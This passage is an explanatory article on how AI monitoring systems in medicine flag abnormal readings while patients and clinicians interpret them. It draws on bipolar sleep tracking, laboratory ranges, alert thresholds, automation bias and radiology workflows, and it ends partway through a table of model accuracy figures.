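# How AI systems and people divide the work of flagging and interpreting high-stakes health readings

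## What the system reports and what people decide

Hospitals, clinics and makers of wearable devices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to monitor health data such as scans, blood results, hospital records and wrist movements at night. In one common arrangement, the system only reports that an observation falls outside an expected range, and people work out what caused it, how serious it is and what to do next. The system's report is called a flag, the expected range is the baseline, and the people's judgement is the interpretation. The monitored person usually makes the interpretation together with an advisor, a qualified professional such as a doctor, nurse or psychologist.

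In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that conventional instruments (such as thermometers and laboratory analysers) supply data for the clinician to interpret, whereas many newer AI systems supply diagnostic suggestions and estimates of risk. Limiting such a system to flagging readings may therefore be a choice rather than a technical necessity.

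### From measurement to decision

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder wears a motion sensor on her wrist. People with this illness have episodes of depression and of mania, with more or less stable periods in between. Mania means at least a week of abnormally elevated or irritable mood. *Sleep disturbance as a marker of postpartum psychosis risk* lists inflated self-esteem, impulsive behaviour and a reduced need for sleep among the symptoms of mania, which are severe enough to disrupt daily life or require a hospital stay.

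First, a sensor records movement, and software uses the recording to estimate sleep. This step can also depend on input from the person. In *Sleep Disturbances in the Prodromal Phase of Mood Episodes*, Knapen, Snippe and colleagues (2025) tracked 13 patients for 180 days. The patients filled in a sleep diary each morning, and the software used it to select which hours to analyze for sleep.

Next the software needs a baseline, which its designers can take from a population or from the person's own past. The choice matters a good deal for sleep. In *Can Sleep Parameters Predict Upcoming Mood Episodes in Bipolar Disorder?*, Ulrichsen, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025) had 29 people log their sleep for a year. The group averaged 7.9 hours a night, but one participant averaged 4.7 hours and another 10.3. A 4.5-hour night would be normal for the first of these two but very unusual for the second.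 A personal baseline, however, takes a stretch of good health to measure. Knapen and colleagues required five stable weeks. Of the 11 patients who had a mood episode during their study, three had no such period beforehand, and the researchers left them out of the analysis, which a working service could not do so easily.

The woman in the example does have a stable record. She sleeps 7.5 hours on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a single night from her average) of 0.8 hours. Then she sleeps 4.5 hours on three nights running. For each night the software computes the deviation:

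(4.5 − 7.5) / 0.8 = −3.75

Each night is 3.75 standard deviations below her mean. If her sleep followed a bell curve exactly, a night that short would occur by chance about once in 11,000 nights, or once every thirty years. Real sleep doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, so the figure shows only that these nights are very unusual for her.

A rule then determines whether the deviation is flagged. Knapen and colleagues marked every value more than three standard deviations from the patient's stable average. For this woman, that rule would flag any night under 5.1 hours. Developers and clinicians set such rules in advance, and a threshold closer to the average misses fewer episodes but raises more false alarms. The woman's phone shows the message "Your sleep is 3 hours below your average."

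Up to this point, software and the people who configured it have done the work. Now the woman and her psychiatrist interpret the result and decide what to do. They might conclude that she may be becoming manic, or something quite different, and they might decide to wait, protect her sleep, meet sooner or change a drug. Knapen and colleagues cite an earlier case of their own in which sensor readings led to treatment. The sensor showed a patient falling asleep later and sleeping less, and the patient received 1 mg of lorazepam, a sedative.

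Designers can also have the software do some of the interpretation. In *Technology-Based Early Warning Systems for Bipolar Disorder*, Depp, Torous and Thompson (2016) divide such a system into five parts: a platform such as a phone or wearable, the inputs it collects, a statistical model, decision rules, and feedback to the patient or others. The statistical model links changes in the inputs to later episodes and estimates the risk of a new one. A warning of "raised risk of mania" is already partly an interpretation, so designers decide where flagging ends and interpretation begins.

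### What the sleep record leaves out

Anyone with the sensor's record can check that the woman slept three hours less than usual, but the record alone is not enough to tell whether she is becoming manic. That also depends on facts about her life that the sensor does not collect.

She may have a newborn, which would be an obvious innocent explanation for short nights but also a reason for alarm. *Perinatal sleep disruption and postpartum psychosis in bipolar disorder* reports that as many as one in five women with bipolar disorder experience postpartum psychosis, a psychiatric emergency that most resembles a severe mood disorder, compared with one or two in every 1,000 deliveries in the general population. It also matters whether sleep loss has triggered her episodes before. In *Sleep and Postpartum Psychosis*, a quarter of the 870 mothers with bipolar disorder who were interviewed said it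 had triggered theirs. Those women had more than double the odds of postpartum psychosis, though the interviewers had no objective record of anyone's sleep after the birth.

She may have worked three night shifts and slept during the day, probably badly, and the software may have handled those days poorly. To keep naps out of their figures, Ulrichsen and colleagues looked for sleep onset only between 20:00 and 05:00 and excluded days with no sleep in that window. A rule like that suits most people, but it excludes days when a night worker sleeps only in the daytime.

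Or she may have changed medication. An antidepressant can trigger mania, or its milder form, hypomania, in a person with bipolar depression. *Sleep and psychiatric disorders* puts the rate at about 5 to 10%. The psychiatrist knows what was prescribed and when it changed, and the woman knows whether she took the pills.

She also knows how she feels. Mania reduces the need for sleep, but a wrist sensor measures only how long she sleeps. It gives the same reading of 4.5 hours whether she wakes up miserable or energetic and full of plans.

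Patients often recall sleeping badly before mania, but studies that tracked sleep as it happened found a weaker link. Across the studies in a review that Knapen and colleagues cite, a median of 77% of patients recalled disturbed sleep as an early symptom. In their own study, Knapen and colleagues found unusual nights before two of three manic episodes, but such nights were no more frequent then than in stable periods, and the researchers could not tell which of them followed a birthday party or an ill child. Ulrichsen and colleagues found that sleep averaged 7.52 hours in the week before mania or hypomania and 7.87 hours on well days, a difference of about 20 minutes that was not statistically significant. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, a review of drug-induced mania, also finds the prospective evidence thinner than the retrospective. Both sleep-tracking studies were small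 (Knapen and colleagues could analyse eight patients), and neither tested a run of three nights as extreme as the one in the example. A psychiatrist would still want to hear about such a run, but these studies weaken the case for automatically inferring mania from short sleep.

Depp and colleagues worry about warnings that reach people who cannot interpret them, do not know what to change, or have no time to act. Recipients may disbelieve a frightening message that comes without instructions. Clinicians can also be unsure how to respond, and they must weigh a possible future episode against the needs of patients who are ill now. Depp and colleagues want systems that help patients make changes as well as warn them.

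### Two older models: the laboratory range and the clinical note

Clinical laboratories have worked with flags for decades. A doctor needs context to interpret a number. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024) gives the example of a result of 51 units, which would be very high for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, but could pass as ordinary for ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Laboratories therefore print a reference interval beside the result. In the modern version, which Gräsbeck and Saris presented in 1969, the interval covers the middle 95% of results from a properly defined group of healthy people.

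A 95% range is set so that one healthy result in twenty falls outside it. The chance of at least one such result grows with the number of tests, and for ten independent tests it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With the same range, a sensor that takes a reading every night would flag a perfectly stable sleeper about 18 times a year.

The interval used to be called the "normal range". Timbrell objects to that name because it adds an interpretation to the result, and a patient may take "outside normal" to mean "ill" and suffer needless distress. The interval can also be based on people who don't represent the patient. Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 levels than other groups, but laboratories derive their intervals mainly from white populations, so Timbrell thinks it likely that doctors have missed deficiencies in Black patients.

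One remedy is to compare each person's results with their own earlier results. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* calls a personal reference interval ideal, since each person's results fluctuate around a set point that differs from person to person. Getting enough data is the practical obstacle, because a fully personal interval typically needs at least five samples, as *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* notes. Laboratories already use a crude form of self-comparison called the "delta check", which holds back a result that differs too much from the same patient's previous one so that staff can look for a measurement error.

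Laboratories have never left all interpretation and decisions to people, though. Timbrell describes software that attaches interpretative comments to results, and "reflex testing", in which an abnormal thyroid result automatically triggers a further thyroid test, so a small decision is made without a doctor.

Clinical notes draw a similar line between findings and decisions. *For Whom the Note Scrolls* (Wise, 2024) traces it to Lawrence Weed, a Yale professor of medicine who grew worried in the 1950s about how chaotically his junior doctors recorded patient data. His answer became the SOAP note, whose four parts are Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the clinician observes and measures), Assessment and Plan. By 1973, 73% of US medical schools taught some form of Weed's record, according to *Problem-oriented documentation*. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce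 Noise in Medical Documentation* (Feldman, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the format with a patient who reports a headache and poor sleep. The examination finds normal vital signs and tender temples, the assessment is a headache from stress and lack of sleep, and the plan is a painkiller, stress management and a regular bedtime.

In the sleep example, the sensor's flag belongs under Objective, the woman's account of her newborn or her new energy under Subjective, and "possible early mania" under Assessment. The order of these sections matters. Feldman and colleagues complain that electronic records now put raw data into the note before the clinician has thought about the patient. Wise would let software draft the history and the medication list but suggests keeping it out of "Assessment and Plan" because doctors reflect and learn by writing that part, a reason that would hold even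 if the software were never wrong.

### Forms of the arrangement

Computer-aided detection software draws a box around a suspicious area on a mammogram or live colonoscopy video. The radiologist or endoscopist then decides whether the area is a tumour, a polyp or a harmless fold.

Other software sorts cases by urgency. It analyses each scan on arrival and flags a suspected stroke by moving it up the queue so that a specialist sees it sooner. If the software misses a stroke, that patient may wait behind the patients it moved up.

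Alerts from health records use data that staff already enter. A model combines vital signs and laboratory results to warn of conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some are interruptive alerts, which the doctor must answer or dismiss before continuing to work. Alerts from wearables, like the one about the woman's sleep, often reach the wearer at home, at any hour, before a professional sees them.

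In the newest form, the data come from a conversation in which a chatbot takes the patient's history before the consultation. The chatbot then passes a summary to the doctor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one such system, from Google, with actors playing patients.

### Who does not see the interpretation

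Vedadi and colleagues bar the Google system from giving the patient "individualized medical advice", meaning a diagnosis or management recommendation fitted to that person. The system still works out both and writes them into a SOAP note and a draft message. An overseeing doctor edits these, then either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no interpretation until the doctor approves one, but it can be misleading to say that the system only collects information, because the doctor starts from the system's interpretation.

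Two versions of the sleep monitor would differ in the same way. In the first, the woman and her psychiatrist both see "3 hours below average". In the second, the woman sees the same message, but the psychiatrist's screen adds "probable early mania". The woman could not tell the versions apart, but the psychiatrist would have to form her own view in the first and decide whether to accept someone else's in the second. Withholding the interpretation from the monitored person can spare her a frightening and possibly wrong diagnosis, but it does not keep the advisor's judgement independent. Withholding it from the advisor as well does, but it discards a suggestion that may be right.

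Some systems work without a specialist checking their readings at the point of care. Sánchez describes a trial of one such system, which screened for eye disease, in 900 people with diabetes.

Doctors also hold interpretations back from patients. Since April 2021, a federal law has given patients in the United States fast access to their full records. Wise cites a survey in which 21% of specialists and 26% of primary care clinicians said they had changed how they write down the diagnoses they are considering, nearly always out of concern for patients' feelings.

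### How often a flag is right

Three measures describe a flag's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be true cases, and it matters most to a person deciding whether to believe a flag.

A system with high sensitivity and specificity can still produce mostly false flags when the problem it looks for is rare. Depp and colleagues describe a pilot study in bipolar disorder in which changes in negative mood predicted suicidal thoughts two to three weeks later with 88% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will develop such thoughts, a system with those figures would correctly flag about 18 of the 20. It would also flag 5% of the other 980, or 49 people, so only 18 of its 67 flags would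 be correct, a positive predictive value of roughly 27%. If 200 of the 1,000 were going to develop such thoughts, about 81% of the same system's flags would be correct.

Readers can rely on the system too much or pay too little attention to its flags. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it, or to overlook what it did not flag. A psychiatrist with this bias might see "probable early mania" and never ask about the baby, or see no flag and dismiss a husband's worried phone call. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from receiving many alerts, most of them unhelpful. A clinician who has opened 49 false flags for every 18 true ones has good reason to start skimming, and will then miss some of the true ones.

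## What theory predicts about separating flags from interpretation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were dividing tasks between operators and automation long before hospitals had AI systems. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their model sorts automation by the kind of mental work it takes over.

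### Four stages of automation

A machine can acquire information, analyse it, select a decision, and carry the decision out. In a hospital, a monitor that sounds an alarm at an abnormal heart rate acquires information. Software that combines the heart rate with blood results and reports probable sepsis analyses it. Software that recommends an antibiotic selects a decision, and a pump that infuses the drug unprompted carries the decision out. Designers can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all, so a doctor can still choose the treatment alone after a fully automated diagnosis.

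For the woman with the sleep sensor, the message "Your sleep is 3 hours below your average" is nearly all acquisition, plus one simple comparison. "Probable early mania" is analysis, and "Take a sedative tonight" would be decision selection.

Errors in the early stages should do less damage, because the person's remaining work can reveal them. Suppose the sensor slipped off at 3 a.m. and the software recorded a short night. A psychiatrist who sees only the short night has to ask the woman about it before deciding anything, and learns that she slept well, whereas one who sees a recommended sedative can approve it without asking. Human-factors researchers expect a person's grasp of what is going on, which they call "situation awareness", to weaken as automation takes over more of the task, which would make a failure harder to handle. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees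 fall harder.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe how they tested the idea by pooling 18 experiments ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). People with more automation performed better and had a lighter workload while it worked, but they performed worse than people with less automation when it failed. The rank correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in routine conditions and −0.34 after a breakdown. In the six experiments that compared help with analysing information against help with choosing an action, the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. The −0.90 comes from a handful of experiments at most, because only nine of the 18 measured performance after a breakdown. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

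These results support the flagging arrangement less directly than they may seem to. The drawbacks increased most sharply when automation moved from analysis to decision selection, and diagnosis is a form of analysis. The experiments therefore give a hospital a good reason to stop software from recommending the sedative, but a weaker reason to stop it from suggesting mania. The breakdown figures also come from cases where the automation stopped and people had to take over. A health monitor often fails less noticeably, by missing an episode while its screen looks normal.

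Researchers also dispute whether the effect holds for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear plant crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and their situation awareness improved. Wickens and colleagues reply that the effect concerns failures of the automation, whereas in this study a plant valve failed to close and the software guiding the crews kept working. They say good guidance might well help people deal with a faulty valve. They add that eight crews per condition may be too few to show a difference, and that the crews' own ratings did suggest they lost touch with what was happening, as predicted. But they concede that their 18 experiments included few real operators in complex settings, and they call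 the question open. Since a hospital ward is closer to a control room than to a student laboratory, the pooled result may not apply to medicine.

### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

A system that reports departures from a baseline needs a rule for when to report one. Decision theory supplies it. Let p be the probability that the monitored person is a case (for instance, that a manic episode is beginning). Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. A flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Silence is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap as silence when

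(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The rule goes back to *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a 2001 paper on making decisions when errors carry different penalties. Teaching slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, start from the same principle of minimum expected cost and explain that the less probable answer can be the better choice. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag anyone whose chance of being ill is above 1/20, or 5%, including a person who is 94% likely to be well.

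*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives an example from tumour surgery, where experts often recommend a 10% threshold for the probability of malignancy. At that threshold, a surgeon accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. At 5%, the surgeon accepts up to 19 for each one on a malignant tumour, and at 40%, up to three for every two.

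Whether nine is the right number depends on how bad a needless operation is compared with a missed cancer, which no scan can show. The same guide notes that the answer may vary with the patient, the health system and even the clinician. A woman who lost her job during her last manic episode may gladly put up with many needless phone calls, while another may find each alert so frightening that she would rather risk a missed episode. The clinic that pays a nurse to make the calls may have a third view. Somebody has to set the threshold before the first alert goes out. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) classes setting thresholds as a value judgement and recommends making such judgements explicitly instead of ad hoc.

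In practice, clinicians often choose a threshold from a list. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows the clinical team several possible thresholds, with the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value at each. The team then weighs accuracy against the number of alerts its staff can handle. One option is the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which adds sensitivity to specificity and gives a percentage point of each the same weight. If 1% of patients are cases, sensitivity is calculated on 10 people in every 1,000 and specificity on the other 990, so a team that uses the index is acting as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

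Some systems never calculate a probability. The sleep researchers' rule of three standard deviations still implies how much worse a missed episode is than a false alarm, but nobody can work out how much without knowing how often a night that short comes before an episode.

The formula also supports dividing the work, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what people do about it. If a flag leads only to a phone call, the woman and her psychiatrist might accept 19 needless calls to avoid one missed episode, which gives a threshold of 5%. If it leads straight to a sedative or hospital admission, they might want a probability of 40% first. If the system only flags people, at 5%, someone then has to find out which of them are above 40%. An advisor can do that by gathering more information.

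### What an independent reader adds

People who rely on intuition tend to misjudge how much an advisor can narrow down the possible cases. If software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the condition, it flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of its 107 flags are correct, so its positive predictive value is 7.5%.

Now a doctor examines all 107 flagged people. She recognises 90% of cases and 90% of non-cases, and her errors are independent of the software's. On average, she confirms 7.2 of the 8 true flags and 9.9 of the 99 false ones, so about 42% of the flags she confirms are correct (7.2 of 17.1).

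The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before anyone looks, the odds that a person is a case are 10 to 990. A flag multiplies them by 8, because the software flags 80% of cases and 10% of non-cases. The doctor's confirmation multiplies them by 9, because she confirms 90% of cases and 10% of non-cases. The result is 720 to 990, or a 42% probability, as before. But multiplying by 9 is valid only if the doctor is as good at spotting the software's mistakes as she is at judging anyone else.

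Suppose instead that the doctor is busy and accepts half the flags without examining them. That half contains 4 true flags and 49.5 false ones. From the other half, she confirms 3.6 true flags and about 5 false ones. Now 7.6 of the 62 confirmed flags are right, or 12%, so most of the benefit of her review is lost even though she is as skilled as before.

| Arrangement | Cases found, of 10 | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
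|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| Doctor examines every flagged person | 7.2 | 9.9 | 42% |
| Doctor accepts half the flags unexamined | 7.6 | 54.5 | 12% |
| Doctor examines all 1,000 people, and either a flag or her own finding counts | 9.8 | 188 | 5% |

The doctor who accepts flags with little scrutiny finds slightly more cases than the careful one, because she has fewer chances to dismiss a true flag. But each extra case comes with about 111 extra false alarms, so her policy makes sense only if missing a case is more than about 111 times as bad as a false alarm.

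A conscientious doctor can also lose her independence from the software. If she has only the sleep record to go on, she may mistake a week of night shifts for mania, as the software did. Suppose she examines every flag but recognises only half of the false ones. She then confirms 7.2 true flags and 49.5 false ones, giving a positive predictive value of 13%, hardly better than if she had skipped half of the flags. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of software that reads photographs of the retina, similarly concludes that arbitration, in which a further reader settles disagreements, can correct the software's errors only where the human readers do not share them.

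The way radiologists work with AI can help keep their judgment independent of it. Several radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that they look at the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the software's output and then return to the X-ray. This order gives them a diagnosis of their own to compare with the output. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, 14 of 17 radiologists would give AI to the first of two readers and 12 to the second, but only 6 would give it to the panel that settles disagreements. Withholding AI from the panel would let it make a fresh judgment, whether or not the radiologists intended that.

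None of this helps the people whom the software did not flag. In the example there are 893 of them, including two cases, and a doctor who reads only flags never sees either one. She also dismisses 0.8 true flags on average, so she and the software together miss 2.8 of the 10 cases. If she had examined all 1,000 people herself, she would have missed one. Using the software cuts her workload by almost nine-tenths but adds nearly two missed cases.

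Recovering those cases requires looking at everyone. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding inside the skull, found no overlap between the bleeds missed by radiologists and those missed by software. It presents this as a sign that the two make errors by different mechanisms, and suggests that combined reading could eliminate nearly all misses. But independent errors might explain the result just as well. If each independently misses 5% of bleeds, both will miss only about one in 400, and a modest sample may well contain none. In either case, combined reading has this benefit only if the radiologist reads every scan, including those the software passed as clear.

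### When a person improves on the system

Most obviously, a person can add information that the system lacks. The radiologists in the mammography study complained that their software could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones, and that it flagged the after-effects of surgery and radiotherapy as possible cancers. A radiologist who knows about the operation can dismiss such a flag with confidence. This advantage may not last, since developers can add earlier images or surgical records to the input. They could likewise add a question about night shifts to a sleep monitor. It would be harder to add a way of learning whether a woman who says she feels wonderful seems like herself to her husband.

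A person with no extra information can still help, even if she is less accurate than the system overall, as long as she can tell when it is wrong. A doctor who is worse on most cases but reliably spots one kind of mistake improves the result, provided she leaves the other cases alone, which is the hard part. If she overrules the system whenever they disagree, the final answer is always her own, and the benefit of the system's greater accuracy is lost.

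Counting a doctor's correct overrides is a poor way to check whether she knows when to defer to the system. A doctor who dismissed all 107 flags in the example would be right 99 times, or 93% of the time, but would have made the system useless. Dismissing every flag makes sense only if a miss is less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm (99 false alarms divided by 8 correct flags). Experiments measuring how well clinicians choose when to defer give little reason to assume they have this skill.

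Some computer scientists therefore want software to make the choice. In the simplest version, the system decides the cases in which its confidence exceeds some cutoff and passes the rest to a person. Another method, learning to defer, also uses records of what people decided in past cases. For each new case, the algorithm estimates how likely the system and the person each are to be wrong. It hands the case to the person when her expected errors, plus the cost of her time, come to less than the system's expected errors. A doctor might be less accurate than the software on most scans but much more accurate on scans of patients with metal implants, and the algorithm would learn to send her those.

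Whereas a flagging system passes on people who look ill, a deferring system passes on people whom it would probably misjudge and a doctor would not, including some who look well. Deferral could therefore catch some cases that a doctor who reads only flagged cases would never see. But no one checks the cases the system keeps, so it has to estimate both its own chance of error and the doctor's correctly. Software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score when the patient is of a kind that was rare in its training data. Doctors' accuracy also varies, and a system that learned from a rested team may send the same cases to an exhausted one.

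### Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles

According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, suggested that AI read the radiology cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. His argument starts from an experiment with 227 radiologists. The software outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but showing them its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar calls this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

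In July 2025 Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a broader case for separating the roles in an editorial in *Radiology*. Most hospitals that use AI have the radiologist and the software examine the same image, hoping that two judgements are better than one. Rajpurkar and Topol think that radiologists cannot tell when to trust the software, so combining the judgements encourages both neglect of its output and bias towards it. They would give the radiologist and the software separate parts of the work. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, lists three workflows.

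In the AI-first workflow, software does the initial tasks, such as assembling the patient's history from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the doctor-first workflow, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. Case allocation sends some cases to AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both. Carey, in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, reports that the two informatics leaders favour case allocation. They describe three ways of doing it: AI can rule out normal scans, or either the patient's risk or the complexity of the case can determine who reads the scan.

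Only the AI-first workflow resembles an arrangement in which a system reports and a person interprets, and Carey notes that the editorial considers the software for it unready for wide use. The doctor-first workflow is nearly the reverse. One application that the editorial praises turns a radiologist's detailed findings into a short impression with specific diagnoses and management recommendations, so the radiologist observes and the software interprets. When AI clears normal scans by itself, no person interprets them. Rajpurkar and Topol therefore support separate roles but do not insist that people do the interpreting.

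Other specialists draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, interviewed Rajpurkar and two radiologists a few months before the editorial appeared. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford holds that people and AI together do better than either alone. He takes the recent studies in which AI alone outperformed AI with experts to show that clinicians need training. That is possible, but evidence that training works would make his view more persuasive. He does not object to AI working unsupervised on screening scans that are almost certainly normal, but he wants a person to judge each result in detection and triage.

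Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a company that runs radiology practices, wants every AI finding to go to a specialist who could have read the image unaided. She also says that patients do not want autonomous AI care. She is closer to Rajpurkar on ruling out disease, and told Orenstein that a negative result from AI is more reliable when a disease is rare. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the software look better than it is. In the example of 1,000 people, 99.8% of those without a flag are healthy, but 99% of the whole group is healthy, so software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99% of the people it cleared. A hospital that wants AI to clear scans alone should ask what share of the cases the AI misses, which is one in five in this example.

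AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to allow AI to read images unsupervised until supervised AI was in wider use and had a documented record of safety.

Separation also doesn't remove the biases as cleanly as its supporters suggest. A radiologist who reads an AI summary of a patient's history is less likely to notice an omission than a misplaced box on an image. Rajpurkar allows that the evidence of bias comes from narrow tools and that broader systems might differ, though he has a commercial interest in such systems because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which is building one. The two also expect the boundaries between their proposed workflows to "often blur", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge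 imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, and they want pilot programmes to test them. Such pilots are badly needed, since *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review published six months later, found that most studies still evaluate algorithms without the radiologists who use them.

### How much interpretation a flag contains

All these schemes assume that someone can say where reporting stops and interpretation starts. A recent design for patients with chronic disease shows how easily that boundary can shift. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a system that drafts reports on how well patients are keeping to their treatment. A language model works from medication lists, readings from home devices and a short dialogue with the patient. The designers say they restrict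 the model to organising data, which they call "bounded preparation", and leave decisions to the physician. A physician must approve everything before it reaches the patient.

Yet each draft covers what happened, why it matters and what to do next, and the system also labels every case "urgent", "attention" or "stable". "Your blood pressure was above 150 on nine days" would report what happened. Explaining why that matters is interpretation, and advising what to do next is what Parasuraman and colleagues call decision selection. The software has produced a version of everything except the approval. In that respect it resembles the Google system that writes a diagnosis and plan for an overseeing doctor.

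The "urgent" label also depends on a value judgement. If a patient with hypertension skips a daily blood pressure check, a fixed rule escalates the case to urgent, whatever the other readings show. The designers prefer false alarms to the risk that a missing reading could hide a dangerous change, and many physicians would agree. But a patient who forgot to use the cuff gets the same red badge as one whose pressure is climbing, and the badge affects whose case a busy physician reads first.

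Three physicians tried the system on 24 cases. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the text on average and rated the drafts at 4.86 on a ten-point scale, where 5 stood for the quality of their usual handwritten reports. The recommendations scored lowest, at 4.42. One case raised a minor safety concern, and none raised a serious one. The physicians did not feel they had saved time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the physicians having to verify everything in a document they are responsible for.

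The physicians may have edited the drafts lightly because the drafts were good, or because physicians who start with a plausible "why it matters" tend to leave it unchanged. The pilot does not show which, because it did not compare the drafts with reports the same physicians had written on the same cases before seeing the drafts. The drafts saved no time, which suggests that the physicians did check the text. But checking a finished interpretation is a different task from forming one, and the calculation with the 107 flags shows how much that difference matters.

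A stricter design could drop the labels and the last two parts of each draft, but some interpretation would remain. Even for a message like "Your sleep is 3 hours below your average," someone had to decide to measure sleep, set the baseline and the threshold, and send the message to the woman at breakfast rather than to her psychiatrist on Monday. A monitor that sent her every reading would avoid some of these choices, but she would have to find the unusual nights herself.

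Flags contain different amounts of interpretation, and one useful way to compare them is by what a reader can check. The woman can check the three hours against her sleep record, and she can ignore the message if she thinks the threshold is too low. She cannot check "urgent" in the same way, because the word combines the reading with somebody's view of its likely cause and of how much risk is acceptable. A designer who wants to use such a label can print the reading and the rule beside it ("urgent: no blood pressure reading for two days"), so that the physician can accept that readings are missing without agreeing that this is urgent.

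## Accuracy studies of the flags themselves

Careful wording helps a reader only if the system flags the right people. To check this, researchers run the system, usually on stored data, and compare its flags with what happened to the patients. In most of these studies, nobody acts on the flags, so the results cannot show whether patients benefit. A correct flag may arrive too late, or contain only what a psychiatrist learned from the patient's husband the day before. Sánchez therefore wants researchers to measure how clinicians perform with and without a system, no matter how accurate the system is on its own.

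Accuracy is harder to measure once staff act on the flags. If a nurse phones a flagged patient and the call prevents a manic episode, the flag looks like a false alarm in the records.

### How a watch record becomes a prediction

Software that detects mania from watch data must be trained on days when the wearer was manic and days when she was not. In *Using Wearable Device and Machine Learning to Predict Mood Symptoms*, Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) collected such data from 24 patients with bipolar disorder at a Taipei hospital, following them for six months on average. A Garmin watch recorded steps, distance, floors climbed, sleep and heart rate. On Sunday evenings an app reminded the patients to fill in one questionnaire about depression and another about mania. If a patient scored above 13 for mania, the researchers labelled the previous seven days manic. They set this threshold low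 to catch early symptoms. This gave them 59 manic days and 1,956 others.

They then trained six algorithms to tell the two kinds of day apart. XGBoost, which performed best overall, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It gives each day a probability of manic symptoms, and the day is flagged if that probability is above a cutoff. Because a model usually does too well on the days it learned from, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with a different part held out each time.

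### Why 91% accuracy can be a poor result

The best model for manic symptoms had an accuracy of 91%, an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.25. The accuracy and AUROC look good, but the F1 score for the same flags looks bad.

Accuracy is the share of days that the model classified correctly. Only 3% of the days were manic, so a program that always answered "not manic" would be 97% accurate but miss every manic day.

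AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. Many papers shorten it to AUC. Here it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen manic day a higher score than a randomly chosen other day. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. An AUROC of 0.88 is respectable, but with 33 other days for every manic one, most flags can still be false.

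The F1 score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision. Here the sensitivity was 0.50 and the positive predictive value 0.17:

F1 = 2 × 0.17 × 0.50 / (0.17 + 0.50) = 0.25

This kind of average stays close to the lower of its two numbers. It also excludes the ordinary days that the model correctly did not flag, which account for most of the 91%.

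| Model for manic symptoms | Accuracy | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not manic" | 97% | 0.50 | 0% | no flags | 0 |
| AdaBoost, watch data only | 94% | 0.74 | 8% | 8% | 0.08 |
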